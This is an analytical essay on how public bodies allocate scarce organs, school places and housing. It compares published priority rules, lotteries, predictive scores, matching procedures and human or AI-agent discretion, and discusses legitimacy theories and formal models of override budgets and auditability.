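# Public Priority Rules and AI Discretion: Evidence from Organs, School Places and Housing

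## Rationing by rule, score, lottery and judgement

Governments and the bodies they supervise hand out many things that are too scarce to give to everyone who qualifies, such as donated kidneys, places at popular schools and subsidised flats. They can choose the recipients by a rule published beforehand, leave each case to the judgement of an official or a doctor, or combine the two. Computer programs now do part of this work, and some newer ones exercise judgement. A survey can show whether the public accepts a way of choosing, but not whether it has good reason to.

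A scarce public good is something a public body controls or regulates, and more people qualify for it than can receive it. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) model this as an agency with B units of a good that N people need, where B is smaller than N and nobody gets more than one unit.

### Organs, school places and homes

In the United States, a national network under federal oversight sets the rules for allocating donated organs. Regional organisations recover organs from people who have died and enter each one in a computer system, which produces a "match run", a ranked list of candidates for that organ. For lungs, the ranking uses a published numerical score. *Organ transplant*, a guide from UNOS, the non-profit whose computer does the ranking, describes the waiting list as "a giant pool of patients" rather than a queue. The transplant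 team of the first patient on the match run accepts or declines the organ, and after a refusal the offer moves down the list. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), about 100,000 people are waiting at any time, most of them for a kidney, and there were just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. The official OPTN/SRTR annual data report counted 167,230 people who were on a list at some point in 2024. The British list is far shorter, with 8,280 patients at the end of March 2026 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

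School places are scarce in a different sense, since a school system can have room for every child and still have too few places at the schools parents want. The Department for Education's *Primary and secondary school applications and offers* shows that in England the number of pupils needing a place in the first year of primary school peaked at 641,572 in 2016/17, while the number of places peaked at 713,090 in 2019. Yet one family in six missed its first-choice secondary school in 2025, according to *Schools*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Gould, 2026). New York City assigns high school places centrally through deferred acceptance, a procedure that uses pupils' ranked preferences and schools' priorities. About 72,000 pupils received offers in 2025, and 59% got their first choice, according to Chalkbeat's *Fewer Black and Latino students win offers to attend specialized high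 schools* (2025). Nearly 30,000 did not. NYC Public Schools' *2024 Admissions Cycle Data Release* (2024) shows 70,807 applicants and 67,805 offers to schools they had listed, so about 3,000 applicants got no offer from any school on their list.

The United States has no national waiting list for housing for homeless people. Local networks of agencies and charities hold the subsidised homes and the accompanying support. Most networks run a shared intake process called coordinated entry, in which staff assess and rank people. For years, staff often used a short vulnerability questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to do this. The closest measure of national need is a count that volunteers make on one night each January. *Who is homeless in America?* (McKay, 2026) reports a 2025 count of 745,652 people, 36% of whom were sleeping in cars, parks, stations and other places not meant for it. *Homelessness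 in the U.S. saw its largest drop* (Ludden, 2026) gives a more recent figure of nearly 700,000. Both figures understate the need because the count excludes people who have lost their homes and are staying with family or friends.

### Five households and two flats

Suppose a council has two flats to let, one on the ground floor and one upstairs beside a primary school. Five households qualify, and all but Dunne's could live in either flat. Dunne can manage only the ground floor.

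| Household | Situation | Months waited | Points | Forecast chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Couple in a damp rented flat | 60 | 10 | 5% |
| Brandt | Single man in a night shelter | 8 | 21 | 50% |
| Castillo | Mother and three children in one room | 30 | 35 | 10% |
| Dunne | Retired wheelchair user in a flat up two flights of stairs | 40 | 16 | 40% |
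| Evans | Young woman who has left a violent partner and sleeps at a friend's | 2 | 20 | 15% |

A **queue** serves whoever has waited longest, so the flats go to Adeyemi and Dunne.

A **lottery** does not use the information in the table. Each household has two chances in five, and on one draw the winners are Adeyemi and Evans. Agencies can also weight a lottery. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) mentions American jurisdictions that gave residents of more vulnerable neighbourhoods better odds of emergency rent assistance during the pandemic.

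**Fixed categories** sort people into a few ranked groups. If households with no home of their own come first, Brandt and Evans are in the top category. In the strict version, which Moon and Guha call hierarchical prioritisation, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the stock runs out partway through a category. In their model, all n members of that cut-off category have the same chance, r/n, where r is the number of units left. With one flat to let, Brandt and Evans would each have a one in two chance and the other three households would have none. Their second version gives each category a share of the stock in proportion to a weight. With two flats and equal weights, one flat goes to the two households without a home of their own, who each have a one in two chance, and the other goes to the three with a bad home, who each have a one in three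 chance.

A **points score** adds up the points people have assigned to stated attributes. The council here gives applicants 10 points for each child, 20 for having no home of their own, 10 for a disability and one for every full six months of waiting. Castillo comes first with 35, Brandt comes second with 21, and Evans misses out by one point.

A **predictive score** also ranks people by a number, but the number is a forecast of an outcome, made by a statistical model trained on past cases. For Johnson and Zhang, the difference is that people set points by deliberating about what should count and for how much, whereas a model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in historical data. If the council ranks by the forecast in the last column, the flats go to Brandt and Dunne, and Castillo, who is first on points, falls to fourth.

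A **matching procedure** uses both applicants' preferences and the priority order for each flat or school. Suppose wheelchair users have priority for the ground-floor flat, families with children at the school next door have priority for the upstairs flat, and waiting time decides between the rest. Dunne gets the ground-floor flat and Castillo gets the upstairs one. If Castillo had not wanted to live by the school, the upstairs flat would have gone to Adeyemi.

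**Professional judgement** lets a trained person choose after considering each case as a whole. A housing officer visits all five households and picks Castillo because of the children and Evans because her partner is looking for her. **Petition** gives the good to those who ask for it, or who ask most effectively. The Adeyemis have written to their councillor every month for five years, and a head teacher has sent a letter about the Castillo children, so those two households win.

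The eight methods produce eight different pairs of winners, and each household wins under at least three of them, though nobody's circumstances have changed. Johnson and Zhang compare such methods by how precisely they target need and by whether they use impersonal records or someone's knowledge of the particular person. A lottery targets need least precisely. Only the officer's visit and the head teacher's letter rely on knowledge of the person.

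### Published rules, secret rules and reasoned judgement

Debates about "rules against discretion" often mix up two distinctions. One is between a priority rule, which fixes in advance who comes before whom, and case-by-case judgement. The other is between disclosing how the choice is made and keeping it secret, and either is possible with a rule or with judgement.

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
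| **Priority rule** | The council prints its points table, and Evans learns that she lost by one point | The council applies the same table but keeps it in a drawer |
| **Judgement case by case** | The officer chooses freely and publishes the reasons | The officer chooses, and the households learn only the result |

The bottom right-hand cell is opaque judgement. The secret rule is also undisclosed, but it is as consistent as the published one, so a second household exactly like Evans's would also get 20 points. However, Evans cannot check the sum, and she could not find out if the council changed the table next month. Under reasoned judgement, nobody could have predicted the officer's choice from a table, but Brandt can read why he lost and answer the reasons, much as a litigant can appeal against a court's written judgment. Disclosure can also be partial. A council may publish its criteria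 but not the weights, or tell applicants only their own scores.

An experiment that compares a published rule with opaque judgement changes two things at once. If people prefer the rule, the experiment cannot show whether they prefer it because it is a rule or because it is public. Johnson and Zhang partly avoided this problem. They asked American parents how a school district should choose which pupils get scarce tutors, and described every method, including a school counsellor's judgement, as considering the same two factors, family finances and academic performance. Parents therefore knew which factors the counsellor would consider, so their preferences about the counsellor do not carry over directly to an official who discloses nothing.

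### Where discretion enters

Discretion is the freedom to choose among outcomes the rules leave open, or to depart from the rules. Even the printed points table allows discretion in three places.

Judgement enters first when somebody writes the rule. If the council doubles the points for a disability, Dunne rises from 16 points to 26 and takes Brandt's place. With a predictive score, somebody still has to choose which outcome to forecast. A model that forecast days of school missed would be unlikely to put a single man at the top of the list.

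Next, somebody has to establish the facts to which the rule is applied, and different officers could give Evans different scores even though the rule and her circumstances stay the same. She is staying with a friend, so an officer who followed the definition used in the American one-night count would not class her as homeless and would cut her score from 20 to zero. An officer who recorded her injured back as a disability would raise it to 30, and she would get a flat.

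The last opening is the override, a decision to depart from the rule in a particular case. The officer accepts that Brandt has 21 points and Evans 20, but houses Evans because of the danger she is in.

In American organ allocation, a computer ranks the patients, but much can depend on what hospitals decide before and after the ranking. Hospitals set their own criteria for putting patients on the list, so a patient turned down by one hospital may get a transplant through another. Transplant teams can also decline an organ offered to a listed patient, and some decline far more than others. ABC News quotes a kidney specialist, Syed Ali Husain, on a large study that found about a sixteen-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney. Part of the gap reflects skill, because some surgeons have more experience with difficult organs. Even so, patients can't tell much about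 how long they will wait from the ranking rule alone.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should accept its decisions. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker actually has that right, regardless of what people believe. A secret points table that favoured councillors' friends might be widely accepted while it stayed secret, and an honest lottery might anger most of the people who lost. Johnson and Zhang found such a gap. Parents with less education were more likely than graduates to see counsellors' judgement and parents' requests as fair, although earlier research had found that both methods tend to favour better-off families. Those parents may have had good reasons, such as knowing things about their children that are not in any record, but their approval does not show that the methods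 treat them well.

Researchers measure acceptance in several ways, which may give different results. The simplest is to ask people. Johnson and Zhang had parents choose the fairer of two methods and then mark how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 5. When the alternative was a simple rule, 61% chose a predictive algorithm, but the average mark was 3.17, not far past the midpoint. An average like that can come from indifference or from strong feelings that cancel out. Johnson and Zhang also asked which method the district should use, after telling parents about a flaw in the algorithm. They note that these answers may reflect efficiency or personal advantage as well as fairness.

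People's behaviour is stronger evidence than their stated opinions, but it is harder to interpret. Complaints and appeals show discontent only among people who know they can complain, so a secret rule may attract few. Compliance includes whether families hand in their documents and whether officials follow the ranking. Withdrawal means leaving the system, for example by refusing to register as a donor or by paying for a private school. NYC Public Schools pointed out that its 2024 offers reached parents before private school deposits were due. People can also approve of a system without taking part in it. HRSA, the federal agency responsible for transplants, cites a 2019 national survey in its *organ donation statistics* in which 90% of American adults supported organ donation and 60% had signed up as donors. Some of the supporters who had not signed up may distrust the system, and others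 may simply never have filled in the form.

### How an AI agent differs from a fixed score

A points table always turns the same entries into the same score. So does a predictive model, at least until somebody retrains it. Neither provides a way to ask Evans a question or read the head teacher's letter.

An AI agent can do both. It is an AI system that takes decisions or actions over several steps, usually built on a language model, a system trained on text that responds to questions and instructions in ordinary language. Given the five files, an agent might write to Dunne for medical evidence, decide that sleeping at a friend's counts as homelessness, work out the points, recommend Evans over Brandt despite the points, and draft letters explaining the outcome to each household. It would then have used discretion over the facts and the override, and also over the rule if the council had asked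 it to propose the weights. Telling it to "apply the published table" removes only some of this discretion, because the table does not define what counts as a home.

The agent's letters complicate disclosure. Anyone can add up Brandt's points and check the council's sum, but an agent's explanation may be fluent and relevant without describing what produced the choice, and rewording the same file may change the answer. Human officers also give reasons that are not their real ones. But a city has many officers, whose differing leanings partly offset one another, while a single agent could handle every file in the city and bring the same leaning to all of them.

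## Arguments for publishing the rule and for leaving room to judge

People argued about rules and discretion in public services long before software was involved, and much of the argument comes from hospitals and administrative law. Supporters of publishing the rules mostly want officials to answer to the people they turn away. The case for discretion is mostly that rules miss too much about each person, though some of its supporters add that a society copes better with rationing when nobody spells out the criteria.

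### Reasons in public

Several countries with universal health care first tried to make rationing legitimate by setting up national commissions to agree on principles, but the principles proved too vague to settle actual cases. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, the philosopher Daniels (2000) doubts that people can agree on principles, because reasonable people disagree about matters such as how much priority the worst-off should have. He thinks they could still agree on a fair process.

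Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set four conditions for such a process, which they list in an update also called *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008). Publicity means that decision-makers disclose the grounds for their decisions. Relevance means that they rely on reasons the people concerned can agree are relevant. Revisability means that they can change a decision in response to new evidence and arguments, and enforcement means that somebody ensures they meet the other three conditions.

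None of the four conditions requires a priority rule. A housing officer who chose freely, published the reasons and heard appeals could meet them all, given some outside enforcement. A council that printed its points table without explaining why a child is worth 10 points would fail on publicity. Daniels places the approach between "explicit" rationing, which follows principles stated in advance, and "implicit" rationing, which leaves them unstated. Daniels thinks the reasons have to develop over time, as decision-makers meet real cases. The framework is therefore an argument against secrecy, but it doesn't settle the choice between rules and judgement.

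Critics have asked who decides which reasons are relevant. The usual answer is "fair-minded" people, whom *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes as seeking terms of cooperation they can justify to each other. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* shows how this can go wrong, using the case of an Israeli committee that refused to admit patient organisations as members. Committee members mostly defended the refusal on the grounds that patients' representatives would be biased. The committee also published its transcripts late, which made them less useful to anyone who wanted to object.

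A harder problem is that agreeing on which reasons are relevant does not settle how much each should count. Brandt and Evans could accept that danger, illness and waiting time matter and still disagree about who should get the flat. Daniels concedes that the committees in the study, which decided whether to adopt new medical technologies, never had to compare very different benefits for different groups of patients. Defenders can reply that a decision may be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they think it is wrong. This reply works only if the households have good reason to think the procedure is fair.

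### Limits on officials, and fairness as people see it

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, worried more about judgement itself. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Davis accepted that no government can work by rules alone but thought officials had far more discretion than they needed. He wanted governments to confine, structure and check it. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits. For example, a council might let officers override the points table only when two applicants are within five points of each other. Structuring it means controlling how officials use the discretion they still have, for instance by making them publish their policies, give reasons and follow precedents. If an officer houses Evans because of the danger she is in, the next applicant who has fled a violent partner can cite her case. Checking it means having a superior, an appeals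 body or a court review decisions.

Davis wanted to remove only unnecessary discretion, but it is often hard to tell in advance which discretion is unnecessary. Limits can also lead officers to use discretion where it is harder to see. An officer who is not allowed to override the table can still count Evans's injured back as a disability, leaving no override to review.

Psychologists have studied what makes people regard procedures as fair. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure: it is consistent across people and over time, keeps out self-interest and prejudice, uses accurate information, provides a way to correct mistakes, takes account of the concerns of everyone affected, and respects accepted ethical standards. Tom Tyler put more weight on whether officials listen, act neutrally, show respect and seem to mean well. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports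 his survey of 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see these authorities as legitimate, even when the outcome had gone against them.

These criteria do not all favour a published rule. A points table is consistent but gives Evans no chance to explain why she can't go home. A visit from the officer gives her that chance, though she cannot know whether Brandt got an equally careful hearing. Tyler's evidence comes from the police and the courts, where a good outcome for one person rarely prevents one for another.

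Perceived fairness is also a doubtful goal on its own. The legal scholars Bowers and Robinson observe that people defer to authorities they see as legitimate, which gives the state broad discretion. An agency that was good at seeming attentive could win acceptance for bad decisions.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle a question in advance, and standards, which leave it to whoever decides the case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A council uses a rule if it gives 20 points to anyone who has had no tenancy for 28 nights, and a standard if it tells officers to favour people without adequate housing.

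A rule takes more work to write than a standard because somebody has to think through the cases beforehand, but it then takes less work to apply. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that which takes less work overall therefore depends on how often the question arises. Suppose the council needs 300 hours to draft its 28-night definition and half an hour to apply it to each applicant, while the looser wording takes 20 hours to draft and four hours to apply. The rule takes an extra 280 hours to draft and saves three and a half hours per applicant, so it saves time overall once there are more than 80 applicants.

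Rules produce mistakes near their cut-offs. Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, cite a report that Italian doctors lowered the cut-off age for ventilators to 75 early in the pandemic. If the aim was to save as many years of life as possible, that rule could wrongly exclude a fit 76-year-old and admit a 74-year-old with a failing heart. A standard such as "the best prospects of recovery" would avoid those two errors but produce others whenever an exhausted doctor misjudged a patient. Those errors would be harder to detect because there would be no fixed cut-off to check the doctor's decision against.

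Publishing the rule makes decisions more predictable, so applicants can work out where they stand and make plans. They can also see which changes in their circumstances would raise their priority.

*Second-Order Decisions*, a study of how people choose ways of making decisions, argues that no method is better in the abstract. It treats delegation as a way of passing the burden of a decision to someone else. A vague standard does this too, and in a housing office the burden often falls on whoever is at the front desk.

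### What the form leaves out

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for the teachers, police officers, social workers and housing officers who deal with the public directly. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that no script can cover their work, because situations vary too much and part of the job is responding to a particular person. Adding rules may not help much, since officers faced with many conflicting rules have to choose which ones to apply. Lipsky argued that these choices, taken together, are the policy the public gets.

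In Lipsky's account, street-level workers have too many clients and too little time, and they cope by making people wait, discouraging awkward cases and favouring clients who are likely to succeed. He did not conclude that frontline judgement is usually good. An officer may use discretion to understand the danger Evans is in or to get through a busy afternoon, and the file may look the same in both cases.

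A form would leave something out even if a careful officer with plenty of time filled it in. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat distinguishes between seeing people as cases and seeing them as actors in the story of their own lives. As a case, Evans is a row in a table, with two months waited, no children and no home. Her story is that she left a violent partner, he is looking for her, and the friend who took her in may soon want the sofa back. Rows make it easy to compare thousands of people, so they suit questions of comparative justice, such as whether the council treats men and women alike. Stories include causes and intentions, which help with questions of what philosophers call noncomparative justice, or what one person deserves regardless of how anyone else fares.

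Kiviat found both kinds of argument in American disputes over credit scores. Critics compared scores across racial groups, which they could do only because the records reduced people to comparable cases. When they objected to counting medical debt, they told stories about individual circumstances instead. Someone taken to hospital unconscious in an ambulance did not choose to run up a bill, but a credit record that lists only the unpaid amount cannot show that.

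Stories are hard to compare in large numbers, some people tell them better than others, and a sympathetic listener may let bias back in. If the officer hears Evans's story but only reads Brandt's form, the two have not had the same chance. Kiviat concludes that a full moral assessment needs both ways of seeing people. That supports a rule with some room for exceptions, but it does not settle how much room or who should hear the stories.

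### Keeping hard choices out of sight

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, offers an explanation for why a public body would want to conceal its criteria. The book is about how societies allocate things such as scarce medical treatment and military service. *Fair allocation systems* (2022) summarises the four methods Calabresi and Bobbitt described: markets, politically accountable bodies, lotteries and custom. Custom is mainly a way of running the other three without openness or accountability, rather than a separate method.

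Their argument starts from values that a society cannot honour all at once. People say that life is priceless and that everyone counts equally. If their government buys 100 kidney machines for 150 patients, it has put a price on life, and whoever picks the 100 has treated some patients as more deserving than others. A published criterion puts that ranking in writing. A society can avoid this by leaving the choice to a body that gives no reasons, such as a jury, or by letting people believe the shortage is bad luck. Once people see through one method, the society moves to another, which in time offends a different value.

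Calabresi and Bobbitt explained this evasion without endorsing it. In a passage that *Fair allocation systems* quotes, they concede that "subterfuge may bring us peace, for a while" but favor honesty. Concealment can also hide prejudice. In 1960s Seattle, a group known as the "God committee" decided which patients would get dialysis. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, quotes a later verdict that the committee relied on "criteria of social worth heavily weighted toward economic status".

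A lottery can be fully open and still spare the people in charge from ranking lives. Perry and Zarsky report ethicists' view that it lets decision-makers keep a clear conscience, and they think the same is probably true of queues. They add that both methods have the drawback of silencing patients' personal stories.

Leaving rules unstated also has a more practical defence. *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care* (Mechanic, 1992) compared three ways to ration care: charging patients, setting explicit administrative rules, and letting doctors use discretion within a fixed budget. Charges deter necessary as well as unnecessary care, and they deter poor people most. Rules let a central authority draw on more evidence than any single doctor has, and Mechanic wanted them for decisions such as which services insurers should pay for, but thought they were too crude for individual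 patients because treatment is uncertain, medical knowledge changes fast and patients' wishes differ. Some statistical models already predicted deaths among critically ill patients better than experienced doctors did. But a doctor always knows something about the patient that is not in the model, and there is rarely evidence that this information is irrelevant.

A rule can also be hard to sustain politically, because it will treat some people who care little about the treatment and exclude others who want it badly. Those excluded have strong reason to protest, and a small group with a sympathetic story can often make a government back down. A doctor with discretion can consider how much a patient wants the treatment, although this also rewards patients who are confident and well informed.

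In *Just Health Care Rationing*, also from 1992, Fleck objects that doctors and families have no authority to settle such matters privately. He argues that citizens should decide what counts as a fair share through informed public discussion, and that private judgement should operate only within the limits they set. Mechanic's preferred safeguards, such as grievance procedures, peer review and the threat of malpractice suits, do not meet this objection, because they all take effect after the doctor has chosen the criteria.

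They are also of little use to patients who do not know that care has been rationed. In the survey reported in *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, nearly two-thirds of participating hospital physicians said they had rationed care at the bedside, and they did not always tell the patient. Mechanic later gave more weight to fair process and transparent reasons, according to *Patient- and population-level health consequences of discontinuing antiretroviral therapy*.

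A formal procedure does not shut out privilege either. In 1961 a powerful senator wanted dialysis for a friend at the University of Washington, where a committee chose the patients. The plan was to bypass the committee by treating the friend as a research subject. The need to disguise the bypass as research suggests that the procedure at least made favouritism more awkward, though some people take the episode as proof that rules are useless against the powerful.

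### Which principle to publish

A public body that decides to publish its priority rule still has to choose a principle for it, and philosophy offers none that fits every good. Jon Elster studied how institutions allocate scarce goods and burdens and found that they develop their own principles, which he called local justice. Das sets out three of these principles in terms of welfare. An institution can choose the people who are worst off before the allocation, those who will be best off after it, or those who will gain most from it.

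Suppose a treatment would raise one patient's welfare from 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale, a second patient's from 3 to 8 and a third's from 7 to 9. The first patient has the greatest need, the second would gain the most, and the third would have the best final result. According to Das, American homelessness services mostly go by need, some elite public schools by the final result, and doctors short of intensive-care beds by the gain. Organ systems commonly put the sickest patients first, even though transplanting patients earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that the alternative would leave people feeling that society could abandon them.

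Elster's finding describes what institutions do, but a long-standing practice may still be unfair. Das adds that decisions that each seem fair locally can together harm one group. For example, a family that moves often could lose its place in every local queue that ranks people by how long they have waited. Publishing each rule would at least let someone notice the pattern.

### Rival predictions about publication

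These arguments lead to different expectations about the effects of publishing a rule. One is that people will accept a public body's decisions more readily because they can see that the rule is applied consistently. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* reports that Daniels and Sabin suggest transparent and consistent procedures will make decisions more acceptable to the people they affect. Evans would still lose by a point, but she could check that nobody had done Brandt a favour. However, supporting openness in principle may not lead people to trust the process. The Norwegian clinicians interviewed for *Rationing cancer treatment* all endorsed explicit criteria but lacked trust in the central process for rationing treatment.

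The opposite prediction is that publishing a rule lowers acceptance because it shows who loses. Fleck describes a baby, Michael, whose first six months in intensive care cost a hospital $250,000 that nobody would pay. People troubled by Michael's case are unmoved to read that uninsured poor people have a 10 to 15% higher death rate from cancer. A published rule can turn the people behind such a statistic into particular individuals with a grievance. *Our Certain Fate*, from the British health economics institute OHE, allows that implicit rationing and its equivocation "may enhance satisfaction more than harsh explicitness". It also reports the ethicist Len Doyal's contrary view that explicit criteria are essential. A fall in acceptance would not necessarily justify secrecy, since the public may have learned that the rule is bad.

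To decide between these predictions, researchers would need to compare the same rule with and without disclosure, and to ask winners and losers separately. Losers who see the rule should accept the result more readily than losers who see only the result if consistency matters most, and less readily if exposure matters most. Disclosure could also reassure onlookers while making losers angrier, in which case a survey of the general public would mainly pick up the reassurance.

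Publication may also invite gaming. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles lied about themselves to get a better score, and describes work on using audits to discourage this. Audits do not help when applicants change their circumstances instead of lying about them. Once the council publishes its points table, the Adeyemis can see that giving up their damp flat would raise their score from 10 to 30 and put them ahead of Brandt. Keeping the table secret would not remove the temptation entirely, because caseworkers know the points and can coach the applicants they like.

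## Formal models of overrides, checking and scarcity

Several economists and computer scientists have modeled parts of this dispute mathematically. Their models cover how an official should use a limited power to depart from a rule, whether applicants could tell that an official had ignored the rule, and how ranking affects different groups when there is very little to allocate. The models do not measure whether people approve, but they bear on whether people have good reason to approve.

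### A budget of overrides

Davis wanted governments to confine discretion, and capping overrides would be one way to do it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a caseworker should act under such a cap. In each of T periods, two households arrive and there is a place for one. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can give it to the other household instead, but only K times. K can represent a written quota or the limits that vacancies, managers' scrutiny and workload put on how often staff can depart from a rule.

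An override raises total welfare when the better-off household would benefit more. If a place would add 2 to the worse-off household's welfare and 5 to the other's, the override adds 3. Pokharel and colleagues call this the gain from discretion. The gain is zero if the worse-off household would benefit more, because there is then no reason to override. They assume that the two benefits are independent draws from the same distribution, so an override raises total welfare half the time.

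Let p be the chance that the default is already the better choice, Δ the gain when it isn't, and μ the average welfare per period under the default. V(τ, k) is the most total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left:

V(τ, k) = μ + p·V(τ−1, k) + (1−p)·E[max{V(τ−1, k), Δ + V(τ−1, k−1)}]

Every period brings μ. With probability p there is nothing to gain from an override, and the caseworker keeps all k. Otherwise the caseworker either saves the override or uses it to collect Δ now and goes on with k − 1, whichever is better. Since V(0, k) = 0 and V(τ, 0) = τμ, one can solve the problem by working backwards from the last period.

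The caseworker should therefore override whenever Δ is at least V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1), the value of one extra override from the next period onwards. This threshold falls as the remaining budget grows.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one override. An override helps half the time, and the gain is then exponentially distributed with mean 1, so small gains are common and about one in twenty exceeds 3. In the last period the caseworker has no reason to save the override and uses it if it helps at all. An override saved for that period is therefore worth 0.5 on average (a half times 1), so the caseworker should use it in the first period only if the gain exceeds 0.5. An exponential gain with mean 1 does so with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Since an override helps only half the time, the chance of a first-period override is about 0.30. Holding out for a larger gain adds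 little, because this threshold rule raises expected welfare by 0.80, compared with 0.75 for using the override the first time it helps.

If the mean gain is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5, and the chance of exceeding it is e^(−5/10), the same 0.61. The chance of overriding is still about 0.30, because multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the value of waiting by ten. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, provided the distributions of benefit differ only by shifting or stretching.

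The chance of an override does depend on how the gains are distributed. Suppose nine gains in ten are worth 0.4 and the tenth is worth 6.4. The mean is still 1 and the first-period threshold is still 0.5, but only the large gain clears it, so the chance of a first-period override drops from 30% to 5%. Pokharel and colleagues calculate that the chance is about 35% when households' benefits cluster tightly around the average and about 20% for one distribution with a long tail of very large benefits.

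A housing manager can't tell from a 30% override rate how much good the overrides do. A budget also makes treatment depend on timing. In the two-period case, a household that offers a gain of 0.3 would be refused an override in the first period but could get one in the second. This fits poorly with Leventhal's criterion of consistency over time, even though the caseworker has made no mistake.

The caseworker in the model sees the exact gain, knows what gains to expect later, and wants only to raise total welfare. These assumptions rule out favouritism and misjudgement, so an override can never do harm in the model, and the model is not evidence that discretion is beneficial. Anyone who thinks the worst-off should come first would also count every override as a loss, because each one takes a place from the needier household. Pokharel and colleagues expect a threshold rule to still hold if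 the caseworker sees the gain only roughly, but have not proved it. They also compared the model with placement records from St. Louis, where overrides shifted with vacancies, but simpler explanations fit that pattern too.

### How many people it takes to catch a broken rule

Applicants usually know what they asked for and what they got, but not what other people asked for. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2023) ask how many applicants would have to pool their information to prove that the authorities had not followed the announced rule. A deviation is any allocation other than the one the rule would have produced. A group detects a deviation if the rule could not have given its members what they got, whatever people outside the group had reported. The worst-case auditability index is the size of the smallest group that can detect the deviation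 that is hardest to catch.

For a simple queue, the index is two. Suppose a council lets five flats to the five households, who choose in order of waiting time. Castillo asks for the garden flat and doesn't get it. On her own she can't tell whether somebody ahead of her took it. If she learns that Evans has it, she knows that the council broke the rule, because Evans has waited 2 months and she has waited 30. Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, prove that such a pair exists whenever the rule is broken. Everyone ahead of the first person who got the wrong flat got the right one, so the flat she should have had was still free at her turn. Whoever has it now must be behind her in the queue.

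Deferred acceptance is at the other extreme, since its index equals the number of applicants. The proof works even for three pupils and three schools with one place each. In one such case, Northgate ranks Bea first, then Cleo, then Amir. Southfield ranks Amir first, then Cleo, then Bea. Westbrook ranks Cleo first.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Place under the rule | Place the district gives |
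|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Northgate | Southfield | Northgate | Southfield |
| Bea | Southfield | Northgate | Southfield | Northgate |
| Cleo | Westbrook | Northgate | Westbrook | Westbrook |

Amir, Bea and Cleo each put a different school first, so the rule gives Amir Northgate, Bea Southfield and Cleo Westbrook, but the district swaps Amir's and Bea's places. When the two compare their lists and places, they find nothing wrong, because each lost a place to someone with higher priority there. The district could explain the result by saying that Cleo had put Northgate first. She would have pushed Amir out of Northgate, Amir would have pushed Bea out of Southfield, and Bea would then have pushed Cleo out of Northgate and into Westbrook. Amir and Bea would need Cleo's list to disprove this. If Amir's or Bea's list were the missing one, the district could give a similar explanation based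 on that list. In a city with 70,000 applicants, it would take all 70,000 lists to prove a violation in the hardest case.

An official auditor who inspects a random tenth of the files has about a 1% chance of drawing both files needed to expose a given deviation from a queue. Inspecting half the files raises that chance to about 25%. With deferred acceptance, some deviations can be detected only by an auditor who has every file. Grigoryan and Möller add that proving a deviation in court could mean revealing two people's records under a queue and everyone's under deferred acceptance.

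The index describes the worst case, which for deferred acceptance is a swap that hurt both Amir and Bea and helped nobody. A district might make such a swap by mistake, but not to help a friend. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, therefore count only deviations that make at least one pupil better off, and call a procedure credible if no such deviation can go unnoticed. Deferred acceptance is credible when every pupil can see where everyone went and knows the schools' priorities, because any favour to one pupil would let another see that a school she preferred had admitted someone with lower priority.

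Sirguiado and Xie also reverse one of Grigoryan and Möller's rankings. Immediate acceptance is an older procedure in which schools permanently fill their places in each round, starting with the pupils who ranked them first. Grigoryan and Möller give it an index of two, far better than deferred acceptance, whereas Sirguiado and Xie find it strictly less credible. The rankings differ because two suspicious pupils show each other their lists in Grigoryan and Möller's model, while pupils in Sirguiado and Xie's model see only where others were placed. A district using immediate acceptance can therefore claim, in the second model, that a low-priority pupil got in by ranking the school higher.

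Deferred acceptance loses its advantage when pupils see only their own result, which Sirguiado and Xie believe is closer to normal practice. Two rival procedures, in which pupils trade or waive their priorities, are then strictly more credible. Even one pupil who cannot see the full list may be enough to make a hidden favour possible. Sirguiado and Xie compare whether the procedures allow hidden favours and do not measure how often officials grant them.

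### Checking a result without seeing everyone's file

Publishing every child's school would let families check the results, but it would also compromise children's privacy. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, the economists Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan look for a less intrusive solution. A pupil may doubt whether the system worked out her own place correctly, which they call the verifiability problem, or whether it used the promised procedure at all, which they call the transparency problem.

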